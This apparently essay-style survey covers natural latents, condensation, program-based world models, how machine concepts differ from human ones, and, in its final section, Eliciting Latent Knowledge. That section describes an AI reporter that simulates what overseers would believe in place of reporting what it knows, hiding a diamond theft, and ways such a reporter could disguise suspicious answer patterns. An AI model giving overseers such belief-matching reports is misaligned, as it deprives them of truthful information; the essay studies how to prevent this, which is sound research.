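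Suppose for now that there is only one kind of drink, and each string xᵢ describes one glass of it. Both predictors look for a shared string Λ that meets two conditions:

- Λ plus one extra string per glass is close to the shortest description of all the glasses together;
- for each glass, Λ plus some extra string is close to the shortest description of that glass alone.

The first condition forces everything that several glasses have in common into Λ. The second keeps out anything that isn't in every glass. If the customer finds Λ and the bartender finds Λ′, then

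$$K(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \approx 0, \qquad K(\Lambda \mid \Lambda') \approx 0$$

so a short program can turn either string into the other. If there are several kinds of drink, the two predictors look for a way to sort the glasses so that those in the same group share a natural latent and those in different groups have nothing in common. There is at most one such sorting, so if it exists, they both find it.

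This requires the two predictors to agree on a lot beforehand. They have observed the same glasses and already divide the scene into individual drinks, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". They also use the same reference machine, including the same background knowledge. A human brain and a neural network are very different reference machines, so a description that is short for one may not be short for the other. There may also be no natural latent to find, as in the probabilistic version.

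The result is also about K, which ignores running time. The post illustrates this kind of proof with a short program that runs all programs of a certain length until a particular one halts. A translation between two vocabularies could likewise be a short program and still take longer than the age of the universe to run.

### Condensation

Natural latents describe one summary at a time, whereas a world model needs many, at different levels. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) with the example of an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions. Each notebook behind the desk is tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. A good system minimises the total amount of text the clerk fetches.

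If a visitor in Kirchner's example asks for the first two words, the answer contains three bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word given the topic.

| Notebooks | Bits fetched |
|---|---|
| One for each word, containing the whole word | 4 |
| The topic, tagged for all three words, and one for the rest of each word | 3 |
| The topic, tagged only for words 2 and 3, the whole of word 1, and one each for the rest of words 2 and 3 | 4 |

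Only the second system avoids fetching the topic twice. A system is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches no more bits than the answers contain. Eisenstat proves that any two perfect systems largely match. A notebook and all the more widely tagged ones above it together contain the same information as the corresponding notebooks in the other system. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

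Gillen and Chiang also give an example with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. This reproduces the whole list efficiently, but the model has to use every earlier point to answer a question about a late one. A model with variables for the groups and clusters does much better on such questions. A simplicity prior counts only total length, so it gives little reason to favour the second model if both reproduce the list equally well. Condensation favours the second model because it makes such questions easier to answer.

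Looking up fewer bits usually saves time, so a machine that has to answer many separate questions under a time limit might benefit from a similar arrangement, but Eisenstat's theorem doesn't cover that case. Demski writes that condensation "completely ignores computational cost" and counts only retrieval.

Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. It requires that any single observation be enough to work out every more general variable that applies to it. One can locate a cluster fairly well from a single point, but a single pixel reveals little about the tree it belongs to. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes a less strict version that allows several observations, but expresses doubt that the colours in a visual scene would meet even that. Recovering a tree's position requires pixels from many places, perhaps including a particular branch. The information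 about the tree then gets mixed up with the information about the branch, which is a serious problem for the office camera.

The same survey describes two observers who summarise a random walk by dividing it into intervals at different points. Each variable in one summary depends on a few variables in the other, so the observers' concepts don't match one to one.

The version based on program length has a further problem, which *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* illustrates with a random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. A good code needs about 881 bits for 1,000 such observations. But if each observation has its own notebook, and no notebook can be shorter than one bit, the notebooks take at least 1,000 bits.

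Kirchner tried the condensation score on features from small language models, including GPT-2. One way to find features is with a sparse autoencoder, which is trained so that only a few features are active at a time. Another is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the network's activity varies most. On artificial data with seven known concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible score.

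The second method scored higher than the sparse autoencoder on a task in which the model had to remember which of 50 words came first. Limited to four yes-or-no features, the sparse autoencoder used each one for a single word, such as "the first word is *gym*". Each is true 2% of the time, so the four together contain about 0.56 bits. The second method's features were each true for about a fifth of the words, and four of those can contain up to 2.9 bits. The higher-scoring features were therefore the ones that are harder to put into words. Kirchner did not test whether two good systems of features agree, which is what Eisenstat's theorem is about.

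Both theories assume some agreement and derive further agreement from it. *Condensation and Relevance* describes the shared starting point as a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. If a person and a machine don't already agree on what those variables are, neither theorem applies.

### A model that has to be written in Python

Ruthenis wants to make a world model readable through the choice of language. His argument has four steps:

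1. Set up a powerful compression process, and measure the length of its output in a language that people know, such as Python.
2. If some other language describes the world more compactly, the output will first define that language in Python and then use it.
3. The definition adds to the total length, so the process will look for the shortest one.
4. The shortest definition will build new terms out of earlier ones in small steps. Defining the language through a neural network would take more bits, because the definition would have to state every weight.

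A reader could then pick any term, follow its definition back to plain Python, and work forward again. Ruthenis compares the effort to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. His evidence that such a model can exist is that people understand a body in terms of organs, tissues and cells, and can hold each step in working memory.

The choice of Python affects only a small part of the result. Suppose a world model takes 10 million bits in Python, and a better language reduces this by 10% but takes 100,000 bits to define. The total is 9.1 million bits, and only about 1% of it is written directly in Python. Whether a person can follow the other 9 million bits depends on whether the world divides into parts that people can understand one at a time. Ruthenis explicitly assumes that it does, so his argument also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis.

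The fourth step is doubtful because a program can produce a neural network without listing its weights. In prequential coding, a short Python script can train a network on the data decoded so far and use it to predict what comes next. The resulting network is as opaque as any other. A penalty on computing time might discourage repeating the training on every run, but storing the trained weights instead wouldn't make them easier to interpret.

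Short code can also be hard to read. The shortest program has no patterns left that could be used to shorten it, so its text looks close to random. Demski warns that the shortest program for some data may be "an incomprehensible mess" rather than a beautiful scientific theory. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes practical adjustments will deal with it.

He also argues that translating into a readable language adds only a fixed amount of computation. The added program length is fixed, but an interpreter slows down every step, so the added computation grows with the number of steps.

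Commenters raised other objections:

- **Finding the program.** One wrote that the plan seems to require a revolution in program induction, the automatic search for programs that explain data. Ruthenis answered that a new approach can make a problem much easier, as cars did for people who wanted to travel faster than a horse. He didn't publish the details.
- **Complexity.** Another cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that more powerful computable predictors have to be more complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, yet people can find what they need in it. This seems right, but Wikipedia is easy to navigate because people wrote it for other people.
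- **Choosing what to learn.** There are endless facts about the world, including the wrinkles in shirts, and one commenter thinks a learner needs goals of its own to decide which of them matter. Ruthenis would have people choose the training data instead. In that case, some of the agreement with human concepts would come from their choice.
- **Agents in the data.** A model of a world with people in it has to predict agents, which might be dangerous if it simulates them in detail. Ruthenis suggests leaving agents out of the data where possible. But a model that has never encountered people would have no reason to learn concepts such as a person's goal.

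### World models that are already code

Several systems now learn world models in Python. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of small programs about a video game. One might state that the player dies on touching a skull, and another how fast the player moves on a platform. The system combines their predictions about the next observation o by multiplying them:

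$$p(o) \propto \prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}$$

It adjusts the weights θᵢ to fit the recorded play and deletes programs whose weights are too low.

PoE-World learned models of two Atari games from a demonstration of less than a minute and at most 3,000 further steps of play. In Pong, it lost by about 12 points on average. PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error, lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World was the only method to collect the first key, and it also did so on a rearranged level without a new demonstration. PPO never collected the key, even after 20 million steps.

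The world model for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder, an earlier system, wrote fewer than 100 lines for the same game, and its model predicted that the player could fly. Neither program is the shortest that fits the data, so the comparison doesn't test Ruthenis's argument directly. It does show that a readable model of even a simple game can be long.

PoE-World got its objects from a separate program rather than discovering them. The program turned each image into a list of objects with categories, positions and speeds, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to modify it by hand for each game. They also designed the planner, which works in terms of which objects touch.

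*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder setting, a survival game with crafting, combat and random events. Its system, OneLife, learns from a single episode without rewards or goals. A language model explores the game and then proposes laws, each with a condition and an effect. The system gives more weight to laws that predict well.

To test OneLife, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state with impossible ones, such as a state with a character in a place it could not have reached. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's way of setting the weights and 8.5% for guessing. It did better than PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios. In all three planning tests, it also picked the better of two plans, such as making a sword before fighting zombies.

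OneLife's learned laws capture how zombies chase the player, which nobody programmed into it. But Khan and colleagues rebuilt the game so that its state is a structured list of named objects, including the zombie's position. A language model that has read about zombies can guess a good deal about their behaviour from the name.

TheoryCoder (2025) has two levels. A Python program predicts the effect of each move, and a set of abstract actions, such as opening a door, guides longer plans. People wrote the abstract actions for TheoryCoder, but a language model writes them for its successor, TheoryCoder-2 (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*).

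In a simple labyrinth game, TheoryCoder-2 defined an action for moving onto a target, and it reused that action in a maze and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. All the systems compared solved these easy games, and a language model that just listed the moves used the fewest tokens. On more complex tasks, TheoryCoder-2 succeeded where other systems failed.

The prompt for TheoryCoder-2 includes toy examples of abstract actions, such as eating, which turns something uneaten into something eaten. Ahmed and colleagues call these examples crucial, because without them language models tend to write actions that are too detailed or too general. So people still show the system roughly how general a concept should be.

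| System | Objects | Rules | Higher-level concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | From a detector that people adjusted by hand | From a language model, with weights fitted to data | Object contact, chosen by the designers |
| OneLife | From a game state that people structured | From a language model, with weights fitted to data | No separate level |
| TheoryCoder | From the input format | From a language model, corrected after wrong predictions | Written by people |
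| TheoryCoder-2 | From the input format | From a language model, corrected after wrong predictions | From a language model, guided by toy examples |

These systems show that a language model can write useful, readable rules about objects in its input, but not that compression leads to human concepts, because the objects are already supplied and the model learned its vocabulary from human text. A better model would probably write better rules, but the objects would still come from the input.

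A direct test of Ruthenis's argument would start from raw pixels, search for short Python programs without using human text, and then check whether the result has a variable for the skull. The systems above suggest that machines may also share human concepts for a simpler reason, which is that they learn them from what people write.

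## Why, and by how much, can they still differ from human ones?

Machines can end up with different variables from people because their computing resources, senses, data and tasks differ, and because there are often several equally good ways to summarise the same system. A person could translate or learn most of the differences that researchers have measured. Nobody has yet shown that a network predicts well using variables with no usable human counterpart, though current methods could easily miss such a case.

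Mismatches come in three grades:

- The machine has the same variables in another encoding. It might store a glider's row plus its column, and its row minus its column. A short formula recovers the usual coordinates.
- The machine has finer or coarser variables that a person can learn. It might separate two kinds of glider collision that people had always counted as one, and somebody could learn the difference from examples.
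- The machine has variables with no usable human counterpart. It might store a million unrelated regularities about blocks of cells. A person could check any one of them but could not follow a forecast that draws on thousands at once.

An encoding also has to be practical to decode. If a machine stored the glider's position in encrypted form, it would use the same variables as a person, but nobody without the key could read them.

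### Where the differences come from

A larger compute budget lets a predictor use finer variables. In the traffic automaton, using blocks of N cells cuts the number of updates by a factor of N². A person who needs only rough forecasts might use blocks of 20 cells, while a machine with 100 times the budget can use blocks of two, giving it ten counts that add up to each of the person's. But a bigger budget doesn't always refine the same variables. In the rule 54 experiment by Finzi and colleagues, networks with enough compute seem to have dropped their shortcuts and applied the local rule, which needs no variables for objects.

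Hardware matters because brains have a lot of memory but perform consecutive steps slowly, which *Musings on the Speed Prior* treats as a built-in preference for some algorithms over others. Suppose one method for a task takes 10 steps and a billion bits of memory, and another takes a million steps and 100,000 bits. A brain that manages 100 consecutive steps a second needs a tenth of a second for the first method and almost three hours for the second. A chip that manages a billion steps a second finishes the second method in a millisecond, using a ten-thousandth of the memory the first requires. This is why children, unlike calculators, memorise multiplication tables. How much this affects concepts is unclear, since the brain's preferences surely depend on much more than speed. Neural networks with few layers are also limited to few consecutive steps, so in this respect they may resemble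 brains more than ordinary programs do.

Senses and data can leave the choice of variables open. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object on a circular orbit. Gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, and a spring-like force, which grows with distance, can produce exactly the same motion if they are equally strong at that radius. A longer or sharper recording of the orbit doesn't help distinguish them. A simplicity prior would probably favour the spring-like force, because its formula is shorter and needs less arithmetic.

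A different experiment can distinguish the two laws. If the object is released from rest at twice the radius, the spring-like force initially accelerates it eight times as strongly as gravity does. In Yuan and Liu's set-up, the two predicted distances soon differ by about 0.14 units, and a typical measurement error is 0.1. If both laws are equally likely beforehand, one such release points to the wrong law about 25% of the time, and ten releases together about 1.5% of the time. People can arrange experiments like this, but a machine that learns only from recordings can use one only if somebody recorded it. Even then, if the machine has no information about how its sensor scales distances, it may get every distance wrong by the same factor, which is a harmless difference in encoding.

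What a network is trained to predict also shapes the variables it learns. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks only to predict the next move, using the move lists of 20 million games of Othello, which is played with discs on a board of 64 squares. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, and telling them apart helps little with this task. Vafa and colleagues then trained the networks to output the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one.

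Vafa and colleagues also measured this indirectly. They repeatedly gave each board a random label, trained a network on a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled other games. If a network represents games by their boards, it should label two games alike when they lead to the same board, and usually differently when they don't. On telling different boards apart, a transformer scored 0.84 out of 1 without any training on Othello and 0.62 after it. Its variables had become coarser than the board. A person can easily learn them, because "the set of legal moves" is an ordinary idea to anyone who knows the rules.

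Several summaries can be equally good even when the budget, the data and the task are the same. In the traffic automaton, the road can be divided into pairs of cells starting at an odd or an even cell. The rule is the same everywhere, so both divisions predict equally well and take the same amount of computing. But the car counts from one division don't determine the counts from the other. For example, the roads 10 01 and 01 10 both have one car in each pair. If the boundaries move by one cell, the middle pair contains no cars on the first road and two on the second. Two predictors could therefore both be right even if their variables can't be translated exactly into each other.

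Finally, a machine can store far more shortcuts than a person can. Finzi and colleagues estimate 11 gigabytes of structure for a trillion tokens of text. If that were ordinary prose, reading it nonstop at 250 words a minute would take about 14 years. Such a store may resemble Hashlife's, which is exact and useful but has no entry for a glider. Vafa and colleagues cite research that found "bags of heuristics" inside an Othello network instead of one coherent model of the game. A model becomes unreadable when a single forecast depends on thousands of entries with no common theme, not simply because it is large.

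### State variables from video

An early attempt to have a machine derive its own physical variables shows how easily its encoding can differ from the human one. For *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) filmed nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame, and gave a network only the videos.

The network had to predict the next two frames from the last two, and all the information had to pass through a fairly narrow internal layer. Chen and colleagues estimated how many independent variables this layer contained. If the states lie on a surface with d dimensions, the number of states within a small distance r of any given state grows in proportion to rᵈ. Doubling r therefore gives about four times as many neighbours in two dimensions and 16 times as many in four. A second network then compressed the layer to d numbers.

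For a single pendulum, d is 2. Each frame consists of 49,152 numbers, but the textbook description uses only the arm's angle and how fast it changes. The method found the right number of variables for every system where physicists know that number.

It doesn't determine which variables they are. Any two numbers that determine the angle and its rate of change would do equally well, and nothing in the training favours the textbook pair. Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy as an alternative for the pendulum, though these lose some information, because they are the same whether the pendulum is on its way up or down.

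The learned variables can also be awkward to use. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) compares variables learned with and without a requirement that they change smoothly. The paths of a pendulum and three other systems through the space of learned variables looked highly disorganised without this requirement and became smooth curves when it was added. In principle both versions contain what a physicist would want to know, but a person would find the smooth one much easier to use. Neither short code nor a fast running time guarantees that the variables will change smoothly.

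### Does a network that predicts orbits know about gravity?

Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also represents this force. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system, and it predicted the next position almost perfectly.

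Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to output forces, giving it only 1% of the true forces in our solar system. A network that already represents force should need few examples, but this one's answers were poor. They trained it further on 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for formulas that fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems, and three of the five formulas ignored distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

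Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules instead of a single law. If they are right, its variables may have no usable human counterpart. Two replies from 2026 make that less likely.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the extra training destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment but left the original network unchanged, and looked for a weighted sum of its internal activity that matched the force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. When they trained the whole network further, the correlation was 0.05. All the stars in the extra training data had the same mass, and the network lost much of its information about speed and distance while adapting to them.

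A weighted sum of the raw inputs reached a correlation of only 0.45, so the network had done much of the calculation itself. This suggests that force was present in another encoding, though only roughly, since the readout was off by about 25% on average. It doesn't show that the network uses this information to predict orbits.

Further training can also err in the opposite direction. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulated supernova, and none predicted it well. As one would expect, the simple readout of the supernova's energy was off by 140%. Further training of the whole network reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned the answer during the test.

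Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the network's internal codes for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best weighted sum of these codes explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A network can hardly learn a force that depends on distance if it represents that distance imprecisely.

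Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. The table shows the share of variation explained by a weighted sum of the network's activity.

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
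| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long memory, the network learned Kepler's description, and with a short one it learned Newton's. The second result is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step Δt, the next position follows from the last two by

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where a is the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. A network that sees only two positions and predicts the next one accurately has to calculate a in some form. One that sees 100 positions can fit a curve instead, and its long-range predictions were better, because noise affects a fit to many points less.

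So changing only the network's memory switched it between two sets of variables that people already knew. The long-memory network had learned a description from the 17th century, but someone who looked only for force in it might have concluded that it had learned something strange.

### Birds, furniture and typical examples

Language models agree with people about which things belong together, but much less about which examples are typical. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s. The ratings cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, furniture and fruit.

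A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. Shani and colleagues grouped words with similar numbers, using as many groups as there are human categories. They scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The average score, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. The categories are therefore clearly recognisable, but many items are in the wrong group by human standards.

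People also consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues tested whether models match human typicality ratings by measuring how close the numbers representing each item were to those representing its category name. For most models the correlation with the ratings was below 0.2. The layers that were best at separating categories matched the ratings less closely than the input layer did. This difference seems learnable, since a person could memorise which birds a model represents as typical. The test may also exaggerate the mismatch, because closeness to one word is a crude measure of typicality, and the same model might give quite human answers if asked directly.

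Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress more efficiently than people, at the expense of meaning. The evidence for this is weaker. Their score adds the number of bits that a grouping preserves about individual items to the spread, within each group, of the numbers the model uses to represent those items. The method that forms the model's groups works by making that spread small, so human categories were bound to do worse on this part of the score, whatever their merits.

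### Chess ideas that grandmasters had to learn

The clearest example of machine concepts that people lacked and could learn comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the self-taught AlphaZero for ideas that human players don't have. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles.

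AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that it chose with lines that it rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that separated the two:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

z⁺ is the activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ is the activity after t moves of a rejected one. The inequality must hold at every step, and v should have as few non-zero entries as possible. Each such v is a candidate concept, perhaps a plan that AlphaZero tries to carry out. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

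Fewer than one candidate concept in 50 passed both filters. The first filter kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept applied. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that were easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

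The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Each round had about four puzzles per concept, so a single lucky guess could change a concept's result. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that saw unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped to rule this out, but the study had none.

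In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the grandmaster had not seen it used for such a purpose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

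*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a failure with one concept, which involved gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a puzzle afterwards, because it seemed to leave the opponent a pawn ahead. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero and people share many concepts but weight them differently. For instance, players learn early to bring the king to safety, but AlphaZero makes exceptions more readily.

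At least some of the best players in the world can learn these differences. But the first filter had already removed every concept that another copy of AlphaZero could not learn quickly, so we can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could never use. Although the grandmasters made progress, Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them.

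### Do representations converge as models improve?

Some of these differences may be temporary if models become more alike as they improve. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued for the "platonic representation hypothesis", which is that networks with different designs and training data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if one learns from images and another from text. They compared networks by checking which items each one represented as similar. Natural latents could explain this convergence, since different learners would find the same summaries in the world.

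Two networks could agree with each other but not with people, because they could share a variable that no person has ever used. Networks that place the same items close together may also differ in the fine distinctions that matter for a particular forecast.

The best evidence that machines converge on human concepts comes from systems that never saw human data. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that one can read many human chess concepts accurately from the trained network, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. The network encodes these same concepts in a different form. But AlphaZero shares its board, pieces and goal with human players, which removes several of the usual causes of mismatch.

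Shani and colleagues found little evidence that larger language models match human categories more closely. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times larger. In one model they tracked during training, agreement rose from almost nothing to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved only slowly. Their sample did not include the strongest commercial models, whose internal numbers are not public.

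Results from physics are mixed. In Internò and colleagues' simulation of turbulent gas, energy was most readable from the two networks that predicted best, which supports convergence. In their simulation of a giant star, which compared two networks of different designs, the better predictor had an error of 0.05 on the next state, against 0.09 for the other. But its readout of the star's energy was off by 95%, against 26% for the other. At least in this case, how readable the energy was depended more on the network's design than on how well it predicted.

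AlphaZero may have approached human concepts first and then moved beyond them, and other strong enough learners might do the same. Many human concepts became readable during a period of rapid learning, when AlphaZero also acquired much of its knowledge of openings. Schut and colleagues found new concepts in positions where a late version of AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker one. But they looked only in such positions, so their study doesn't show when most of the new concepts appeared.

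## Would a charge for computing time help an AI report what it knows?

A charge for computing time might help in a middle range of cases, where a program that answers questions honestly is longer than a dishonest one but runs faster. If the AI's variables are close to human ones, the honest program is probably shorter anyway, so the charge isn't needed. If they are very far from human ones, the honest program is likely to be both longer and slower, so the charge counts against it.

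Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* by imagining an AI that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, is given a plan of action and the start of a video from the vault's camera, and it predicts the rest of the video. The AI then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to understand, and one of them might leave a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief steals the real one.

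To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick somewhere in its variables, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They train a second component, the reporter, to read those variables and answer questions. They train it only on simple situations in which they are sure of the answer. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the reporter to answer truthfully in the other situations too.

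### Two reporters with the same training score

A direct translator answers questions by looking up the answers in the AI's own world model. If that model has a variable for the contents of each position in space, the translator searches the positions until it finds the diamond, then reports whether that position is inside the vault.

A human simulator takes only the video from the predictor, works out what a person watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer. When the thief fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

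The two give the same answers on the training questions, because people's beliefs are correct there. If people make mistakes on those questions, the simulator fits the training data better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that this problem is general. Suppose the training feedback is always correct, but the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation. A training method with no preference among equally capable AIs may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the training feedback contains mistakes with a learnable pattern, every AI that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. The problem exists even when the AI and the people share the same variables, as the proof assumes.

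*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get an AI to report what it knows through its training data. A language model learns to respond to overseers of varying quality, and in use it is told to answer as if for an ideal one. This still relies on the model generalising correctly to an overseer better than any in its training. The alternative is to favour the translator, which reports what the AI knows, based on something other than its answers, such as its length or running time.

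### The argument for charging for time

Penalising length alone doesn't reliably favour the translator over the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the translator only needs to define human concepts in the predictor's terms. But the simulator's length doesn't depend on the predictor, whereas the translator's definitions may grow without obvious limit as more layers separate the predictor's concepts from human ones, for example from fields to atoms, molecules, solid objects and people.

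Running time looks more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to run inference over the whole human model, which means working out what state of the world would explain the video. The translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses, and a trusted person breaks in and then truthfully labels the video. If the break-in combines five weaknesses, a simulator might have to search through about 75 million possible combinations to match the label. The predictor has already worked out what the break-in does to the camera, so the translator can read off the result.

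Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to their own proposal. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may need to read very many of them. The simulator may need only fairly easy inference to answer the training questions, in which case its running time does not grow with the predictor.

Adding harder questions doesn't necessarily help. For example, neither people nor the predictor can work out an encrypted message without the key, so neither reporter can answer a question about what it says. A useful question must be one that the predictor has solved, that people can label correctly, and that the simulator can answer only slowly. The simulator must also have no easy shortcut. In the break-in example, it could save time by reading just the list of weaknesses from the predictor and simulating a person for everything else.

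Even so, Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, because a clever choice of training questions might overcome it. They would also accept the fastest reporter even if it were not completely honest, as long as it contained a direct translator that people could try to extract.

### Making the simulator work harder

One variation also charges the reporter for the computation behind every predictor variable it reads. If the predictor works through events in order, the translator can stop reading once the theft has happened, but the simulator needs the whole video, because the thief's fake picture might later tear and reveal the trick.

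This fails if the thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been tampered with, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is not yet settled. A reporter that stops as soon as it knows what people will believe is then faster than one that has to work out whether the diamond is still there.

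Another variation looks for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose some plans include a step that looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera, such as reading one memory location repeatedly. For these plans, the predictor assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a real rescue of the diamond, and treats the two as independent. The diamond will look safe about half the time.

People don't know what the step does, so they consider the two explanations equally likely. The simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a rescue in about 25%, but almost never both. A penalty for this suspicious pattern would force a dishonest reporter to spend time disguising it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the disguise could still take little time. The reporter might find the errors it has to hide by using a model only twice the size of the human one, which takes much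 less time than reading a predictor a trillion times larger.

### Hubinger's doubts

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger argues that the translator has to score better under the prior than every other way of turning the predictor's variables into answers, so being faster than the simulator is not enough. A very heavy charge for time selects a lookup table of the training answers, so any workable version also has to charge for length. A translator much longer than the simulator may then lose despite its speed. Hubinger has found many extra terms that favour the translator, but none that works without a charge for length.

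The same difficulty came up in the Alignment Research Center's contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which drew 197 proposals. According to *ELK prize results*, some proposals rewarded reporters for giving different answers about situations that look identical on camera. A simulator can pass this test by using the predictor's variables as random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating.

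Christiano and colleagues construct a case in the Game of Life to show how a simulator could be both shorter and faster than the translator. The predictor tracks individual cells, while the people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stand still. To check for an object, the translator needs its exact pattern of cells, so the translator's length and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator's length and running time grow more slowly, because people see larger objects in correspondingly less detail.

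### A cost comparison

The following numbers are invented. A human simulator is a million bits long and takes a billion steps per question. A direct translator needs 30 bits and 10 steps for each predictor variable it reads. A reporter's total penalty is its length plus a fixed charge for every step it takes on an average question.

| Variables the translator reads | Its length in bits | Its steps per question | Charge at which it beats the simulator |
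|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | None needed |
| 100,000 | 3 million | 1 million | Above 0.002 bits per step |
| 10 million | 300 million | 100 million | Above 0.33 bits per step |
| 1 billion | 30 billion | 10 billion | No charge is enough |

A charge for computing time can change whether the translator or the simulator is favoured only between about 33,000 and 100 million variables. Below that range the translator is both shorter and faster, and above it the translator is both longer and slower. Even within the range, the logarithmic charge in Levin complexity (Kt) is too small to matter. With 100,000 variables, the translator runs 1,000 times faster than the simulator, which saves 10 bits, but it is 2 million bits longer.

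We can also include a lookup table for a million training questions, which takes 100 bits and 1,000 steps per question. The translator with 10 million variables is three times as long as the table and also slower, so it loses to the table at every charge. A translator with 100,000 variables beats both alternatives at any charge between 0.002 and about 97 bits per step.

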